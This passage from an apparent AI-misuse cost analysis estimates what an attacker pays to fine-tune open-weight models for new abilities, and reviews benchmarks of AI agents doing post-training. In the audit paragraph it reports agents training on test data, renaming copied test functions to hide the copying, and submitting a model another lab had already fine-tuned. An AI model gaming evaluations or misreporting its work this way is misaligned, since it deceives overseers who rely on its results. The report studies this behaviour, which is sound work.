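### Repeating s1

The first attacker reproduces s1 from its released data. In the low case, everything works the first time and the provider charges by the minute, so 7 GPU-hours cost $14. The attacker's two hours of work are worth another $100.

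In the high case, the attacker rents two machines with eight GPUs each for three hours, to leave time for downloading the model, one failed start and a short test. That is 48 GPU-hours, or $288. Someone less familiar with the software might need two working days, worth $1,600.

The result would be a maths model that anyone can already download for free. The bill is a useful guide to what a different fine-tune would cost if somebody had published an equally good dataset for it.

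### A new dataset from a known pipeline

The second attacker has a recipe but no data in the right subject. Bespoke Labs was in a similar position, although it could reuse the questions from Sky-T1. It paid $800 for teacher output and used 216 GPU-hours for training. A newcomer would probably need several attempts, and at GPT4All all GPU rental came to eight times the cost of the final run. Applying that ratio gives:

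216 × 8 = 1,728 GPU-hours

This costs about $3,500 in the low case and $10,400 in the high case.

The low case keeps teacher output at $800, since DeepSeek-R1's weights are public and attackers can still use it. In the high case, the attacker buys the same amount of text from Kimi K3. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens in early 2025, so $800 bought about 365 million tokens. At Kimi K3's price of $18 per million, the same number of tokens would cost about $6,600. Gemini 3.8 Flash would bring the cost to about $1,370, if it would generate the examples.

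Checking costs almost nothing if software can do it. If an expert has to read 1,000 examples, the 167 hours estimated earlier cost $16,700 at the higher wage of $100 an hour. GPT4All's "four days work" could mean 32 hours of labour by one person, which costs $1,600 at $50 an hour, or a total of 160 hours by five people, which costs $16,000 at $100 an hour.

This estimate assumes the pipeline works in the new subject. OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss in cybersecurity by training it on another model's successful attempts, and the result shows that the pipeline may not work there. An attacker could spend the whole amount and end up with a model no better than the one they downloaded.

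### A new ability without data or a recipe

The third attacker has to work out how to teach the skill. SERA is the best guide, because the work took eleven months and produced a method nobody had published. The low case counts the $63,000 of computing that can be reconstructed from SERA's paper, plus one person working full time for eleven months (1,760 hours). It leaves out the two approaches the team tried first.

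The high case counts 32 GPUs for the entire eleven months:

32 × 730 hours × 11 × $6 = $1.54 million

The estimate also includes pay for three people for the whole period, to match SERA's researcher and two engineers. This overstates SERA's own labour, since two members of the team joined late. The estimate also uses the hourly rate for GPUs, which few people would pay for that long. At the price SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in March, the same GPU time would cost about $600,000.

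SERA could use existing programs as raw material and an existing test to measure progress. An attacker working in another subject might have neither. The low case therefore includes $15,600 for a test of 156 questions, the size of the one OpenAI built. The high case includes $200,000 for experts to write 1,000 training and test questions, at two hours each.

| Line | Repeat s1 | New dataset, known pipeline | New ability, no recipe |
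|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| GPU time | $14 to $288 | $3,500 to $10,400 | $63,000 to $1.54 million |
| Teacher output | $0 | $800 to $6,600 | Included in GPU time |
| Specialist data and checking | $0 | $0 to $16,700 | $15,600 to $200,000 |
| Skilled labour | $100 to $1,600 | $1,600 to $16,000 | $88,000 to $528,000 |
| Total | $114 to $1,900 | $5,900 to $49,700 | $167,000 to $2.3 million |

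The third bill is more than a thousand times the first in both the low and high cases. Its upper end falls within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, although that budget covered only GPU time. This agreement only roughly supports either number, because the budget is a round assumption and the bill estimate rests on a single project.

The third bill also assumes success. If an attacker has to keep trying until something works, the average cost is:

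expected cost = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the attacker's cost would be between $500,000 and $6.8 million. Nobody has measured that chance, and a later attempt would be cheaper than the first if the attacker had learned from the failure.

The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so an attacker who spends eleven months improving a base model may find that a newer free model already does better. If ordinary developers are pursuing the same ability, waiting could be the cheapest method.

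A stronger base model would increase GPU costs, at least for the largest models. Holding all 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 in memory takes 17 H100s, and training requires additional memory.

### Whether AI agents can replace the staff

Labour is the largest item in the first bill and a substantial one in the other two, so the totals would change a good deal if software could do the work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can by giving AI agents a small base model, a target test, one H100 and ten hours to raise the score. The agents get no starter code, set strategy or human help, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page. The full benchmark has 28 tasks, pairing each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with each of seven tests.

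In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model's score on HumanEval, a programming test. It searched the web for training data, wrote a script and added a filter to remove test problems from the data. Its first training run timed out after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, fixed an error in loading the model and trained again on 30,000. The score rose from zero to 37.3 percent in 9 hours and 20 minutes, with $4.62 in API fees.

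Rank and colleagues put GPU time at up to $30 per task. A run with Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in their March 2026 results, cost $600 to $750 in API fees. If a run covers all 28 tasks, as the $4.62 figure suggests, that is $21 to $27 per task. A complete attempt, including failed runs, would then cost little more than an hour of human labour, which is $50 in the low case.

The March results were modest. Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained base models and 51.1 percent for the developers' own fine-tuned versions. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models reached 18.1 percent when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt.

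Agents did better on narrow targets. On a test of function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's own fine-tuned version. Google trained its version for many purposes, while the agent trained for only one, but an attacker would usually have only one purpose too.

Agents have improved quickly since then. The table gives some results from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) for Qwen3-4B, one of the benchmark's base models that the paper covers.

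| Who did the fine-tuning | Average | Function calling | AIME | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | Not given | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Alibaba | 44.8 | 84.0 | 26.7 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79 percent of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version. The best agent in March had closed 36 percent, but that figure is an average over four base models, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Kimi K3's result matters more for misuse because the model nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8 overall and its weights are public, so a provider can't cut off someone who runs their own copy.

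Further gains are likely. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several tools that raise scores on the benchmark by giving agents a fixed workflow or a record of what they have already tried. RSI-Dojo produces many practice tasks so that a model can learn the work and depend less on such tools.

Somebody still has to check the results. Rank and colleagues' automated audit raised 23 flags for training on test material or similar violations, 12 of them in 84 runs by Opus 4.6. One agent renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Another submitted a model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned, after its own attempts had failed. An attacker who trusted the score would discover only later that the model had learned nothing useful.

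An agent could probably now do nearly all the work in the first bill. Replacing the labour with $27 in API fees would bring the total to between about $40 and $320. An agent could also do much of the work in the second bill if the subject has a test that software can grade, although the benchmark's models are at most about a tenth the size of s1's and fit on one GPU.

The evidence is weakest for the third bill. PostTrainBench gives agents a test to aim for, but a new ability may not have one. In the March experiments, scores were about 10 to 12 percent after one hour and rose steadily with more time. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours, but Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five, and when the researchers allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth. The benchmark doesn't measure weeks of open-ended search, which is a much harder task. If agents learn to do it, the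 labour cost of $88,000 to $528,000 would shrink, but GPU time might grow because agents can run experiments day and night.

### Too low for some attackers and too high for others

People worried about misuse can reasonably say that the headline figures make an attack look too cheap. SERA reports a cost of $1,920 for its best model, but the low estimate for developing something comparable is 87 times that. A government that took $1,920 as the price of a new dangerous ability would greatly overestimate how many people could afford one.

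Some of the headline figures are too high for someone who only repeats a recipe. The s1 run costs $23 at the current median price, less than half of its $50 headline figure. Repeating Alpaca costs about $36 at $1.50 per A100-hour, instead of the announced $600, because the data is now free. Sky-T1 is an exception, since its 152 GPU-hours would cost $515 at the median price, slightly more than in January 2025.

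Which reading applies depends on whether someone has already published data and a recipe for the ability the attacker wants. That person may have had no bad intentions. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model in general science or cybersecurity can unintentionally make it more dangerous. Thinking Machines mentions that the winners of a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. If a defensive team publishes such a model with its data, the team has paid the third bill, and an attacker who wants the same skill pays at most the first.

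Biology probably has fewer such shortcuts than cybersecurity, because checking a laboratory procedure takes an expert or an experiment, and neither has become cheaper the way teacher output has.
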